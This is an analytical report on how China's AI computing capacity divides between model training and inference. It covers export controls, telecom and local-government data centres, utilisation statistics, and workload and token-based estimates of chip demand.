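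The growth Alibaba expected also depended on new machines. Wu said in May that the company had no idle chips, and its sales to outside customers grew 64% in the September quarter. A cloud business running at full capacity can't keep growing so fast if it loses some of the computing power it was counting on, whatever its customers use it for.

Alibaba may also have been able to protect Qwen by moving chips away from customers. It was already training the next Qwen model on T-Head chips, and another manager said on the call that any delay should be short. That would give Alibaba a choice that Tencent seems not to have.

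An invented example shows how much this choice can affect what a company reports. Suppose two companies each use 80 Chinese chips at home to serve cloud customers and 20 equally fast Nvidia chips abroad to train a model. Both then lose the chips abroad.

| After the loss | Chips for training | Chips for customers | What managers would tell analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese chips can't train the model | 0 | 80 | The model is late and the cloud is unaffected |
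| Chinese chips can train it, and the model has priority | 20 | 60 | The model is on time and the cloud grows more slowly |

Both companies started with the same division, and both lost chips that they had used only for training. But an analyst who assumed that the affected business had used the lost chips would wrongly conclude that the second company had used them to serve customers. Alibaba's statements don't show whether it is in the second company's position or its cloud customers had been using the foreign machines.

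Tencent's answer is a clearer guide to past use than Alibaba's, because Tencent apparently couldn't replace the lost machines. It is good evidence that at least one large Chinese company relied on foreign chips to train its main model, and strong evidence against the idea that distance makes such training impractical.

### Where the work may go next

Suppliers reacted before the deadline. Nanos and colleagues cite a report by the South Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they couldn't deliver servers already on order, some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had put related loans on hold. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the same article, puts the AI cloud business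 delayed or cancelled since the rule at $12.58 billion, or about 84 billion yuan. This amount can't simply be subtracted from China's capital spending, because foreign owners would have bought most of the machines.

AIAIAI.FYI also reports a prediction that Chinese laboratories may move training to China and run inference abroad, the reverse of what Tencent described. The threshold makes this plausible, because a large training run needs thousands of chips in one place, which now requires a licence abroad, while a company can still rent a few hundred chips without one to serve foreign users. If the prediction is right, capacity outside China will indicate inference by late 2027, although for at least some companies it has recently indicated training.

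Moving training back to China would also raise training's share of Chinese capital spending, even if companies did no more training than before. A hypothetical company might own equipment worth 100 billion yuan in China, including 10 billion for model development, and rent the equivalent of 20 billion abroad, including 15 billion for model development. Its domestic accounts exclude the rented equipment, so development's share appears to be 10%, although it is 21% of everything the company uses. If the company gave up the foreign machines and bought 15 billion yuan of equipment in China for development, the domestic share would rise to 22%. Alibaba expects its AI investment to peak in 2027 and the first half of 2028, when it will be replacing foreign computing with its own chips.

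## State-backed and telecom data centres

Companies that move training back to China from Malaysia will need large sites there, and state-owned organisations control many of them. The three telecom carriers alone own about a third of the country's data centre capacity. Cities and counties have paid for many of the country's intelligent computing centres, the official term for data centres built for AI chips. The central government has also named eight regions where it wants data centres concentrated, under its Eastern Data, Western Compute programme.

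Carriers and local governments own data centres, while the national hubs are the places where data centres are grouped, so their figures can overlap and don't describe a single state programme. For example, China Mobile might own a building in Inner Mongolia, on land from a city government, and lease it to ByteDance. The building could then appear in the carrier's figures, the city's list of AI projects and the hub's total, even though ByteDance owned the chips inside.

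| | Telecom carriers | Local-government centres | National hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom | City and county investment companies, some with private partners | Anyone who builds there |
| Money | The carriers' revenue and borrowing | Subsidies, bonds and advances from local financing companies | Depends on the owner |
| Chips | Increasingly Chinese | Mostly Chinese, often weaker models | Mixed |
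| Main users | Internet companies, government, industry and the carriers themselves | Local government and businesses, if any | Large internet companies in the best sites, few in others |

### What the carriers build

*让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”* (郭, 2026) reports that the carriers hold 28% of the computing-centre market and are profitable overall. In the first half of 2026, China Mobile's revenue from AI computing services rose 130.1%, and China Telecom's AI computing business grew 95%. These growth rates don't show whether the carriers' customers are training models or running them.

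China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) puts the "contracted scale" of China Mobile's AI data centres at more than 7 gigawatts. The phrase could mean capacity that customers have reserved or capacity that China Mobile has agreed to build. Either way, much of it is probably not running yet, since all of China's data centres total just over 24 gigawatts.

Officials associate the largest sites with training. The government's plan for 2026–2030 calls for clusters of 10,000 to more than 100,000 GPUs for very large-scale training, according to People's Daily's *China advances coordinated development of intelligent computing, advanced storage capacity* (2026). TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026) reports that China already had 52 facilities with more than 10,000 AI chips each by the end of June. This national count includes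 sites that don't belong to carriers.

China Mobile installed 18,000 Chinese GPUs in Harbin, at one of the carriers' early large sites, as Pan reported in *China sees glut of AI data centres* in October 2024. If each was about as fast as Huawei's 910B, the site had the arithmetic speed of roughly 6,100 H100s. In theory, it could have repeated the training of DeepSeek V3 in 19 days, although a real run would have taken longer. However, 郭 puts server utilization at clusters of 10,000 chips or more at only 25–40%, even though equipment fills over 70% of their racks.

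The three carriers also develop their own language models, and China Telecom said in 2024 that it had trained a trillion-parameter model on Chinese chips. That is large-scale training, but it is hard to call much of the carriers' model work frontier training, and none of them is among the seven developers whose model revenue Rhodium counted.

Other companies' training may matter more. Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China’s Renewables Excess Capacity?*, suggests that China's large technology companies may rely as much on state-backed data centres as on their own, which would help explain why they spend so much less than American ones. Ma gives no figures for this. If it is right, some of the cost of Qwen or Doubao appears in a carrier's capital spending. How much depends on the contract. The carrier pays only for the building, power and cooling if the tenant rents an empty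 hall and brings its own chips, but also pays for the chips if the tenant rents a working cluster.

### What local governments build

China had nearly 150 intelligent computing centres in operation in late 2024 and more than 500 by June 2026, according to *全国500座智算中心* (赛格大道, 2026). *地方政府布局AI应避免“重投资、轻消费”* (盛, 2026) reports that governments and their financing companies make up about 35% of the investors. Local governments pay for the centres with subsidies, special-purpose bonds and money advanced by companies they own. In December 2024, the central government made borrowing easier by letting local governments use these bonds as starting capital for computing projects. Some local governments also subsidise customers. Beijing and Shenzhen each spend at least 100 million yuan a year on computing vouchers and construction grants.

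None of the thirteen companies in Rhodium's survey is a local-government investor, so most of this money is outside the forecast of 932 billion yuan for 2026. Announced budgets can't be used as a spending figure, because they run over several years and some of the money never arrives. *警惕算力泡沫* (科技四少, 2026) puts the total investment in 128 projects from the first quarter of 2025 at more than 430 billion yuan. Rhodium's figures imply that the companies it surveyed spent about 459 billion yuan on AI in all of 2025, and the local projects can't have spent nearly as much in three months. Wang's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* reports that more than 100 data-centre projects have been scrapped since the boom of 2023.

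Local officials have reasons to build data centres whether or not there are customers for them. According to 赛格大道, their superiors judge them on investment, the number of racks and computing capacity, while companies care about how many racks are in use and the cost of each AI answer. Wang adds that officials change posts every three to five years and want visible progress before they leave. A data centre can open within that time, while its losses come later.

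Some of these centres are large enough for serious training. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) describes a 5-billion-yuan project in Jiashan, a county next to Shanghai, that local officials say is for training new AI models and developing drugs. Its first phase has 15,000 petaflops of capacity, and the second will double that. If officials counted at 16-bit precision, the first phase is equivalent to about 15,000 H100s and could repeat V3's training in about eight days at the same efficiency. Chen names no company that has trained a model there, so the officials' description shows only what they hoped to attract.

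State-funded centres also have less choice of chips. In 2024, Pan reported that many government-backed projects had tacit orders to favour Chinese processors and memory. Government-built centres often had to combine Chinese hardware and software, which made them unsuitable for customers whose models needed Nvidia chips. The rules have since become stricter. In November 2025, Reuters reported that the government had told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, and had ordered those less than 30% complete to remove foreign ones. A draft plan calls for spending about $295 billion over five years on a national AI data-centre network, with 80% of the technology made in China (Constantin, 2026, *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia*).

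These rules push state-funded centres toward inference, whatever their owners intend, because Chinese chips trail Nvidia's by much more in training than in inference. Huawei's best chips are a partial exception, but the carriers and large internet companies compete for them.

### Eastern Data, Western Compute

The central government launched Eastern Data, Western Compute in 2022 to move data centres toward cheap land and electricity. It planned to train models in the west, because a delay of a few hundredths of a second doesn't matter for training, and to keep inference that needs a fast response near users in the east. The programme has eight hubs containing ten clusters. Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers* lists the remote clusters as Ulanqab and Horinger in Inner Mongolia, Zhongwei in Ningxia, Qingyang in Gansu and Gui'an in Guizhou. Other clusters are close to Beijing, Shanghai,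 Guangzhou and Chengdu, so the programme is only partly in the west.

*“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake*, by Irene and Nick, cites 2025 data from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, showing that Hebei, Guangdong and Jiangsu had the most computing capacity. Only two of the four remote hub provinces, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, were in the top ten. Much of the new construction has been in cheaper areas within reach of the large eastern cities.

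The west does have far more AI computing than its own customers need. 郭 gives these shares for mid-2026, with market estimates of demand beside official figures for capacity:

| Region | Share of AI computing capacity | Estimated share of demand |
|---|---|---|
| East | 55.9% | 74% |
| Centre | 10.6% | 12% |
| West | 32.6% | 11% |
| Northeast | 0.9% | 3% |

The plan intended the west to have surplus capacity, which eastern companies were supposed to use for training. But 郭 also estimates that training accounts for only 25% of AI computing. Even if all of China's training ran in the west, about a quarter of western capacity would have to be used for something else or stand idle. In practice, a lot of training stays in the east, where 郭 reports a shortage of high-end training clusters.

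The best western sites do attract large tenants. 赛格大道 lists Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Huawei, DeepSeek and Apple among the companies that have gone to Ulanqab, Qingyang and Zhongwei. Ulanqab has 12.5 gigawatts of built and planned capacity. The 2025 figure of about 1.2 gigawatts excludes planned buildings, so working capacity must have grown much less than a comparison of the two figures suggests. The list of tenants also doesn't show that they train models at these sites. DeepSeek moves machines between training and inference within a day, and Apple presumably needs Chinese data centres mainly to serve its customers.

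Distance is a weaker obstacle than the plan and its critics suggest. In *国家发改委谈全国一体化算力网建设* (中国网, 2026), the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main planning agency, says that signals now take less than 20 milliseconds to travel between the hubs and from every province to the hubs. 郭 reports delays of up to 100 milliseconds between some regions and Shanghai, but even a delay that long would hardly matter for a chatbot. It would matter for controlling a self-driving car, but such work can't account for most of the missing demand.

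Cheap electricity also saves less than the NDRC's figure suggests. The NDRC justified the programme by saying that electricity can be 70% of a data centre's operating costs, but those costs exclude the chips and the building. Irene and Nick cite an estimate that electricity is about 5% of the total three-year cost of a 400-megawatt AI site. If power in the west cost half as much, the owner would save about 2.5% of the total, and a shortage of skilled technicians or a few weeks' delay could easily cancel that saving.

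Ma argues that the government also builds in the west so that data centres will use solar and wind power that the provinces there can't otherwise sell. Power is plentiful in the west, and *The Mirror Scarcity* (2026) describes chips as the real limit. A company could build a 100-megawatt training campus in Ulanqab within a year but might not get enough chips to fill it. A hub that uses surplus electricity as intended may therefore contribute little to training.

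### Empty buildings, idle chips and unsuitable chips

An early warning of a glut came in April 2024, when Shan Zhiguang, a director at a government research centre, said that many places were building to suit equipment sellers rather than demand. In 2025, TechRadar repeated an MIT Technology Review report, based on Chinese publications, that up to 80% of new computing capacity was idle.

Many of those centres were built for training. TechSpot reported in 2025 that their owners had planned to rent GPUs to companies developing their own models and had thought success was guaranteed. Then DeepSeek released strong models that anyone could use. According to *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (心智观察所, 2026), most businesses realised that they didn't need to train a large model from scratch, and demand moved toward adapting and running existing ones. The label "training centre" on a facility from 2023 or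 2024 is therefore poor evidence of its current use.

In September 2026, Everlyn and colleagues described high vacancy in data centres alongside a shortage of AI capacity. Chinese landlords built much of the older space for many small customers, but AI companies want large halls with a lot of power, so new AI sites can fill quickly while older ones stay empty.

On 25 November 2026, Study Times, the newspaper of the Communist Party's Central School, also warned against rushing into computing projects. According to 金融界's summary of the article, the largest internet companies run their advanced chips at full load for training and AI services, while local-government companies have bought low-end and mid-range chips that can't keep up with large models. Many places had wanted an "admission ticket" to the industry and hadn't considered who would use the machines. The article warned that failed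 centres could leave local governments with long-term debt. An editorial in Yicai the next day blamed the rush on the tax revenue and economic growth that a new data centre brings its local government.

Low use can thus mean that a building is empty, that its chips are idle, or that they are the wrong chips. Published figures measure different mixtures of these problems:

| Figure | What it measures |
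|---|---|
| 71.4% (June 2026) | Rack space that contains equipment |
| 36.8% (2025) | Chip-hours used, out of those on offer |
| About 30% | Time in use multiplied by speed compared with the chip's specification |

The first figure covers all kinds of data centres. People's Daily calls it a utilization rate, but it measures the share of racks that hold servers, whether or not those servers are in use. An empty rack wastes building space, which is a smaller loss than an idle AI chip. 赛格大道 describes a site in western China that has room for 100,000 Chinese chips but equipment in less than 20% of its racks. Counting it as a 100,000-chip training centre would greatly overstate the number of chips installed, but its owner may not have paid for the missing 80,000.

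CAICT's 36.8% utilisation figure comes from about 1.4 billion chip-hours used out of 3.8 billion on offer in 2025. A year has 8,760 hours, so 3.8 billion chip-hours is equivalent to about 434,000 chips available all year. China has about 3 million A800s, H800s, H20s, 910Bs and 910Cs. Some of those arrived after 2025 began or have failed, but the statistic still can't cover most of the country's AI chips. It probably leaves out many of the hyperscalers' own machines, so the low utilisation is compatible with Eddie Wu's claim that Alibaba has no idle chips.

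Zhang Jin, a manager at Tencent Cloud, explained the 30% figure at a conference in 2026. According to 科技四少, Zhang multiplied an average speed of 60% of the specification by an average load of 50%. Chips almost never reach their specified speed, so Chinese commentators overstate the waste when they conclude, as they often do, that 70 yuan of every 100 spent on computing is wasted. When DeepSeek trained V3, its chips ran at about a third of peak speed, so its cluster would have scored about 33% on this measure even while working around the clock.

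Some local centres stand mostly idle. 盛 cites one in the west, with about 1,000 chips, where equipment filled less than half the racks and the installed servers were in use less than 30% of the time. It cost more than 30 million yuan a year to run. 郭 puts utilization at 25–45% for most state-owned and western centres of about this size, compared with 60–85% for the best ones.

The brand of chip explains part of the difference. 郭 reports that centres with Nvidia or Huawei Ascend chips have more customers than they can serve, while those with less common brands are mostly idle. Some high-end chips still sell for 70% of their original price after five years. A chip that few programmers know how to use may have no buyers, because moving a model to it takes months of engineering.

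The government hopes to use idle chips by connecting centres in a national network. By 郭's count, 578 groups of machines in 31 provinces have joined. The network could help with inference, since a request can go to any centre that has the right model. It would do little for frontier training, because the machines are scattered and of many makes.

### Why official totals can't be divided by use

The industry ministry puts China's "intelligent computing" capacity at 2,185 exaflops at the end of June 2026. An exaflop here is a billion billion operations a second, or 1,000 petaflops. Capacity had grown by 177% in a year, and the government's target for 2030 is 9,800 exaflops. The total mixes too many different things to be divided between training and inference.

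Official figures often omit the precision of the calculations. Yicai's editorial gives the precision as "FP6", presumably a misprint for FP16, or 16-bit. At 16 bits, 2,185 exaflops equals the computing power of about 2.2 million H100s. If some operators reported their chips' faster 8-bit speeds instead, the true total would be lower, falling to 1.1 million if all of them did. Comparing speeds measured at different precisions is also misleading. Officials in Jiashan said their centre would be faster than traditional American supercomputers, but scientists usually rate those machines using 64-bit numbers.

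Even at a single precision, the same total can come from very different chips:

| One exaflop at 16-bit precision | Chips needed | Combined memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,000 | 3,400 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 3,000 | 4,800 |
| Nvidia H20 | 6,800 | 27,000 |

An exaflop of H20s can therefore generate up to eight times as much text for single users as an exaflop of H100s, although both add the same amount to the official total. The total also includes an old chip's full computing capacity, even if the chip has too little memory for current models or has no customers.

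Official figures for the total also differ. ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026) reports that the NDRC counted more than 2,450 exaflops at the end of July, 12% more than the ministry's figure for a month earlier. 赛格大道 gives the same 2,450 for June and attributes it to the National Data Administration, which belongs to the NDRC. If the June date is right, the two agencies disagree by 12%, but if the July date is right, the gap may reflect rapid growth in capacity.

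Several companies may also claim the same machines. ChinAI's *China's Compute Year in Review* describes leasing deals in which a company took on only 20% of a project but reported all of its revenue to look like an AI business. This is evidence about revenue rather than official capacity, but a carrier, a city and a leasing company that share a site would have similar reasons to claim all its chips. A total built from their reports would need checking for double counting.

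### How much could support frontier training?

We can make a rough estimate by asking what share of the capacity is in use, what share of that trains models, and what share of the training aims at the frontier:

*frontier share = share in use × training share × frontier share of training*

郭's 25% for training is the only national figure here, and it includes training for image generators, self-driving systems and small models adapted for local businesses. The other percentages are assumptions based on the evidence above. The middle case assumes that frontier models use half of the carriers' training capacity, mostly for large tenants, but only a tenth of the local governments' training capacity.

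| Owner and case | In use | Training | Aimed at the frontier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers, middle | 70% | 25% | 50% | 9% |
| Carriers, high | 90% | 25% | 100% | 23% |
| Local governments, middle | 35% | 25% | 10% | 1% |
| Local governments, high | 45% | 25% | 50% | 6% |

The table has no row for the national hubs because their sites already belong to these owners or to private companies. 郭 puts the carriers' market share at 28%, cloud companies' at 25% and other computing providers' at 22%, which leaves 25% for local state-owned platforms. If spending follows those shares, about 5% of what carriers and local governments spend supports frontier training in the middle case, and about 15% in the high case. If training took 40% of the capacity in use instead of 25%, these figures would be 8% and 23%.

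In the middle case, 65% of local governments' data centre capacity is unused, so the 99% of their spending that doesn't go to training can't all be going to inference. Counting all of it as inference would mistake failed investment for demand for AI services.

Local governments are unlikely to account for much more frontier training soon. Rhodium Group expects state-led investment to concentrate on chips rather than frontier laboratories, even if it becomes more aggressive. The carriers' share could rise faster. They have large sites, experience with Chinese chips and the money to buy more, and the American rule gives Tencent and others a reason to look for training clusters in China. If Tencent or another such company rented a carrier's 10,000-chip cluster to train its next model, the carrier's spending would start to support frontier training even though the cluster itself had not changed.

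## Estimates of the split from workloads and market surveys

郭's figure of 25% for training is one of several estimates for China as a whole. Some analysts list the jobs that Chinese AI chips do and calculate how many chips each job needs. Market researchers sort AI servers into training and inference servers. Both methods have produced figures fairly close to 郭's, but they count different things, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

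Nick Corvino of ChinaTalk made the most detailed estimate from workloads in April 2026. Earlier sections used some of his assumptions about how busy chips are. He estimated that all of China's AI chips total 2.8 million H100-equivalents, and a colleague who counted the chips directly got almost the same number.

### From workloads to a number of chips

Corvino first estimates how many H100-equivalents would have to run around the clock to do all of China's inference, and gets 237,000. The largest category with a published figure is paid use of models by businesses, which Corvino bases on American data. OpenAI reported in 2025 that about 200 organisations each used more than 1 trillion tokens a year and about 9,000 used more than 10 billion. Corvino counts each of them at the minimum and assumes that an H100 processes 0.8 million tokens an hour:

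*(200 × 1 trillion + 9,000 × 10 billion) ÷ 0.8 million ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 41,000 H100e*

Corvino then adds rough figures for Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and others, and puts Chinese demand at 50,000, or 40% of the American total. That implies an American total of about 125,000, two-thirds of which comes from Corvino's judgement rather than from OpenAI's data.

| Inference in China | H100e running continuously | Share |
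|---|---|---|
| Paid use by businesses | 50,000 | 21% |
| Surveillance, military, industrial and other uses | 45,000 | 19% |
| Recommendation systems | 30,000 | 13% |
| 300 million casual chatbot users | 1,000 | Under 1% |
| Everything else, including regular chatbot users and video (by subtraction) | 111,000 | 47% |

Corvino has the least confidence in the 45,000. China has 600–700 million surveillance cameras, but outsiders don't know how much of the analysis happens in data centres, and there is almost no public information on military use. The figure for casual users also looks odd. If they each used 1,000 tokens a day and each H100 processed 0.8 million tokens an hour, they would need about 16,000 H100s, so Corvino must have assumed a much higher speed for them.

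The remaining steps turn busy chips into installed chips:

| Step | Calculation | Result (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips installed for inference | 237,000 ÷ 55% | 431,000 |
| Chips installed for training | 298 million chip-hours ÷ 2,336 hours | 128,000 |
| Chips assigned to either job | Sum of the two, before rounding | 558,000 |
| All of China's AI chips | 558,000 ÷ 20% | 2.8 million |

The 55% and the 2,336 hours (four months a year at 80%) follow from the utilization assumptions in the first section. For training, Corvino starts from the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for V3 and adds 50%, because Chinese laboratories have reasons to understate how much computing they use. Corvino then allows for several large runs a year at each of five big companies, work at ten mid-sized developers and five state or military-linked organisations, and the training of image, video and self-driving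 models. The total is 298 million H100-hours a year, about 71 times the adjusted figure for V3.

The last step allows for chips that are in transit, in new clusters still starting up, idle between training runs, or in reserve. Corvino assumes that only 20% of the whole fleet is working at any moment, with a plausible range of 10–30%.

### Three training shares from one estimate

Corvino doesn't give a training share, but these numbers imply that training takes about 13% of chip-hours. Inference takes about 2.1 billion chip-hours a year (237,000 chips × 8,760 hours), compared with 298 million for training.

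| What we count | Training | Inference | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours worked in a year | 13% | 87% | – |
| Chips assigned to a job | 23% | 77% | – |
| All chips | 5% | 15% | 80% |

Training's share is higher in chips than in chip-hours because Corvino's training clusters are idle for eight months a year. Researchers also run experiments all year (ByteDance's engineers ran thousands of training jobs a day), so that schedule better suits a company that does one big run and then waits. If training clusters were active all year at 80% utilization, the same 298 million hours would need only 43,000 chips, and training's share of assigned chips would fall from 23% to 9%.

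The last row of the table leaves 2.2 million H100-equivalents with no assigned use. This row matters most for estimating spending, because buyers paid for every chip, including those without an assigned use. If the owners eventually split these chips between training and other uses in the same proportions as the rest, training will get 23% of the whole fleet. If all of them go to training, its share will be 85%, and if none do, it will be 5%.

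It is unlikely that four-fifths of the fleet is idle. ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus Explained* described a real surplus, which appeared when many companies stopped training new models before inference had grown enough to replace that work. But it forecast that the surplus would end by mid-2025. Since then, Alibaba has said it has no idle chips, and the asking price of an H200 server has tripled.

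The 20% also seems to count idle time twice. Corvino defines it as the share of all chips doing anything at a given moment, but applies it to 558,000 chips, which already include idle ones. On average, only 271,000 of these are busy, 237,000 with inference and 34,000 with training, which is less than 10% of the estimated total of 2.8 million. Even in the data centres that CAICT surveyed, customers used 37% of the chip-hours on offer. Dividing the number of busy chips by 20%, as the definition suggests, reduces the total to 1.4 million.

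Chip prices can also change how spending is split, even if training's share of the chips, measured in H100-equivalents, stays at 23%. If all the inference ran on Huawei's 950DT, at the $20,000 per chip that Epoch AI assumed, its 431,000 H100-equivalents would cost $17.2 billion. If all the training ran on Nvidia's B300, at $40,000 per chip, its 128,000 H100-equivalents would cost $1.5 billion, or 8% of the total. But Chinese companies can't legally import the B300. If the training ran on H200s instead, at the $112,000 per chip that sellers in mainland China were asking in October, its chips would cost $14.3 billion, or 45% of the total.

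### Does the match with the chip count confirm the estimate?

ChinaTalk reported a day earlier that Corvino's colleague Aqib Zakaria had also reached 2.8 million, by counting the chips that China had bought, made, smuggled in or rented abroad. The two compared their numbers only after both had finished. Corvino acknowledges that both numbers may be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

Because they worked separately, Corvino couldn't have chosen the 20% to produce a match. But some overlap was very likely. Zakaria's 90% range runs from 1.8 to 4.8 million, and any fleet utilization between 12% and 31% would have put Corvino's total inside it. The totals in the table below, in millions of H100-equivalents, use the ranges that Corvino considers plausible:

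| Utilization of inference chips | Whole fleet at 10% | 20% | 30% | Training's share of assigned chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 7.2 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 18% |
| 55% | 5.6 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 23% |
| 70% | 4.7 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 27% |

The whole-fleet figure greatly changes the total but doesn't affect training's share, so a match on the total can't confirm the split. If training and inference had each needed 279,000 chips, Corvino would still have reached 2.8 million, with a training share of 50%.

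The two totals also cover different chips. Zakaria includes about a million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent abroad, while Corvino describes the fleet as every chip China has purchased. The rented chips alone are nearly twice the 558,000 that Corvino's workloads need. Companies wouldn't keep renting so many chips without using them, so either Zakaria overestimated the rented chips or Corvino underestimated the workloads.

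Other evidence supports Zakaria's count of about 1.8 million chips inside China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total, implying a total of about 2 million. CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), published by a Chinese trade-promotion agency, gives the official capacity at the end of 2025 as 1,590 exaflops, which equals about 1.6 million H100s at 16-bit precision. These checks aren't fully independent, since Zakaria took many of the chip counts from Epoch AI. They make the supply count more believable than the demand estimate, but they don't show how the chips are used.

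### How much research the training figure includes

At the three developers that Denain and Wu studied, final training runs took 10–23% of research compute. If Corvino had counted only final runs, we would have to multiply the 298 million hours by four to ten. Training would then need 555,000 to 1.3 million chips, or 56–75% of the assigned total.

But that would count the research twice. Corvino already allows for failed experiments, post-training based on human ratings, and ablations, trials that remove or change part of a model to see what it contributes. Corvino also allows about 50 million hours for research that isn't tied to a particular model, such as tests of new designs. Those hours seem to be part of the 298 million, since Corvino doesn't add them later.

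We can instead check whether the estimate implies a plausible amount of computing for final runs. If they took 10–23% of the 298 million hours, they used 30–69 million hours nationwide. Runs described earlier from three developers total about 45 million hours: roughly 10 million for pre-training DeepSeek's two V4 models, 21 million for ByteDance's three-month job, and 14 million for Meituan's LongCat 2.0, after adjusting for its slower chips. This overstates what the three used in any one year, because the runs weren't all in the same year, but it also leaves out Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and every smaller developer.

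The table below compares these possibilities, with inference as Corvino estimated it:

| Case | Training hours a year | Share of assigned chips | Share of chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk's estimate | 298 million | 23% | 13% |
| Final runs of 45 million hours, 23% of research compute | 196 million | 16% | 9% |
| Final runs of 45 million hours, 10% of research compute | 450 million | 31% | 18% |
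| Final runs of 100 million hours, 10% of research compute | 1 billion | 50% | 33% |

The last case is hypothetical, but some companies may be planning something close to it. ByteDance's rumoured model with 10 trillion weights would take about 300 million H800-hours to train on 200 trillion tokens. That run would use as much computing as Corvino assumed for the whole country in a year. An estimate based on V3, a model from December 2024, is therefore probably too low for 2026 and 2027.

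### What 180 trillion tokens a day require

Inference has grown quickly as well. TechNode's *Doubao surpasses 120 trillion daily tokens as usage doubles in three months* (2026) reports that ByteDance's Doubao models passed 120 trillion tokens a day in March. Securities Times' *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026) reports that they had passed 180 trillion a day by June, ten times as many as a year earlier. Both figures come from ByteDance's cloud arm, Volcano Engine.

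At Corvino's speed of 0.8 million tokens per chip-hour, Doubao alone would need:

*180 trillion ÷ 24 hours ÷ 0.8 million ≈ 9.4 million H100e*

That is more than three times Zakaria's total for China. A ChinaTalk reader noticed the same problem with the government's figure for March. That figure was 140 trillion tokens a day for the whole country, which would need 7.3 million H100-equivalents.

DeepSeek's account of serving V3 and R1 gives a very different answer. It processed 776 billion tokens in a day on an average of 1,814 H800s, or about 17.8 million tokens per chip-hour. At that speed, Doubao would need only about 420,000. The answer depends on which of DeepSeek's tokens we count:

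| Speed we apply to all of Doubao's tokens | Tokens per chip-hour | H100e running continuously |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk's assumption | 0.8 million | 9.4 million |
| DeepSeek, output only | 3.9 million | 1.9 million |
| DeepSeek, output and newly processed input | 10 million | 750,000 |
| DeepSeek, all tokens including cached input | 17.8 million | 420,000 |

Cached input explains part of the gap, because it adds to the token count but needs little new computing. It made up 44% of DeepSeek's total, and Doubao's share may be higher. Securities Times gives the price of Doubao 2.1 Pro per million tokens as 6 yuan for new input, 1.2 yuan for cached input and 30 yuan for output. Zhang, in *Token调用量增长超10倍！豆包大模型2.1上线，Seedance 2.5预计7月初正式上线*, puts the average in coding and agent work at 1.96 yuan. If that average uses the list prices, then:

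*1.2 × cached share + 6 × new input share + 30 × output share = 1.96*

For the average price to be as low as 1.96 yuan, at least 84% of the tokens must be cached, even if customers paid for no output. Output can make up at most about 2.6% of the tokens. If all 180 trillion tokens had this mix, at most 28 trillion would need full processing, which about 120,000 H100-equivalents could handle at DeepSeek's speed for uncached work. But Doubao's chatbot users probably repeat much less of their input than coding agents do.

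The number of tokens a chip can process an hour also depends on the model's size. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion weights per token. A chip running at 10% of its peak 16-bit speed would process about 0.8 million tokens an hour with a model that used 220 billion weights per token. The assumption might suit a very large model, but a service with hundreds of millions of users has good reason to use a small one for most of them. 虎嗅网's *美国智库替中国AI算了一笔账* (2026), a summary of Rhodium's financing study, says that Doubao has more than 200 million daily users and earns less than 1 million yuan a day.

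The third reason is batching, which means serving many users at once. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-weight model, an H100 generates about 86,000 tokens an hour with one user and about 8.6 million with a hundred, if we ignore the users' caches. Corvino's speed corresponds to about nine users at a time, which is very few for a popular service.

Some of Doubao's tokens aren't text. Volcano Engine attributes the recent growth mainly to AI video and agents, and SUFE's *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, a newsletter article from a Shanghai university, calls video the main driver. A video token may take much more or much less computing than a text token, so neither speed is a reliable guide. Another ChinaTalk reader pointed out that Corvino had assigned a third more computing to science than to domestic video, an allocation that now seems unlikely.

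Corvino's total for inference may still be roughly right, because Corvino seems to have assumed both far too few tokens and far too few tokens per chip, and the two errors largely cancel out. At 0.8 million tokens an hour per chip, 237,000 chips would process only 4.6 trillion tokens a day, compared with the 140 trillion that the government counted. At DeepSeek's speed, processing 140 trillion tokens a day would take about 330,000 chips.

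The uncertainty is too large to work out the split from token counts. Corvino's training total for all of China is equivalent to 34,000 chips running continuously. That would be 22% of the combined computing for Chinese training and Doubao if Doubao needs 120,000 chips, 7% if it needs 420,000 and 0.4% if it needs 9.4 million.

### Who uses the tokens, and what growth would change

Token counts are more useful for dividing inference between outside customers and a company's own products. Chinese public clouds handled 1,944 trillion tokens of model calls in 2025, according to Securities Times, and ByteDance's Volcano Engine had 49.5% of that, or about 960 trillion. But at the rate ByteDance reported, its Doubao models processed more than 1,500 trillion tokens in December 2025 alone. Most of Doubao's tokens must therefore be missing from the public-cloud figure, presumably because they came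 from ByteDance's own apps.

*China Is Leading the AI Supercycle* (2026), by the market research company IDC, forecasts that China's model-service market will process 40,000 trillion tokens in 2026. If Volcano Engine kept its share of that market, its customers would use about 54 trillion a day on average, or 30% of Doubao's volume in June. This comparison is rough because it sets a yearly average against a single month, and IDC and ByteDance may count tokens differently. But it suggests that ByteDance uses most of Doubao's tokens itself, without earning cloud revenue from them.

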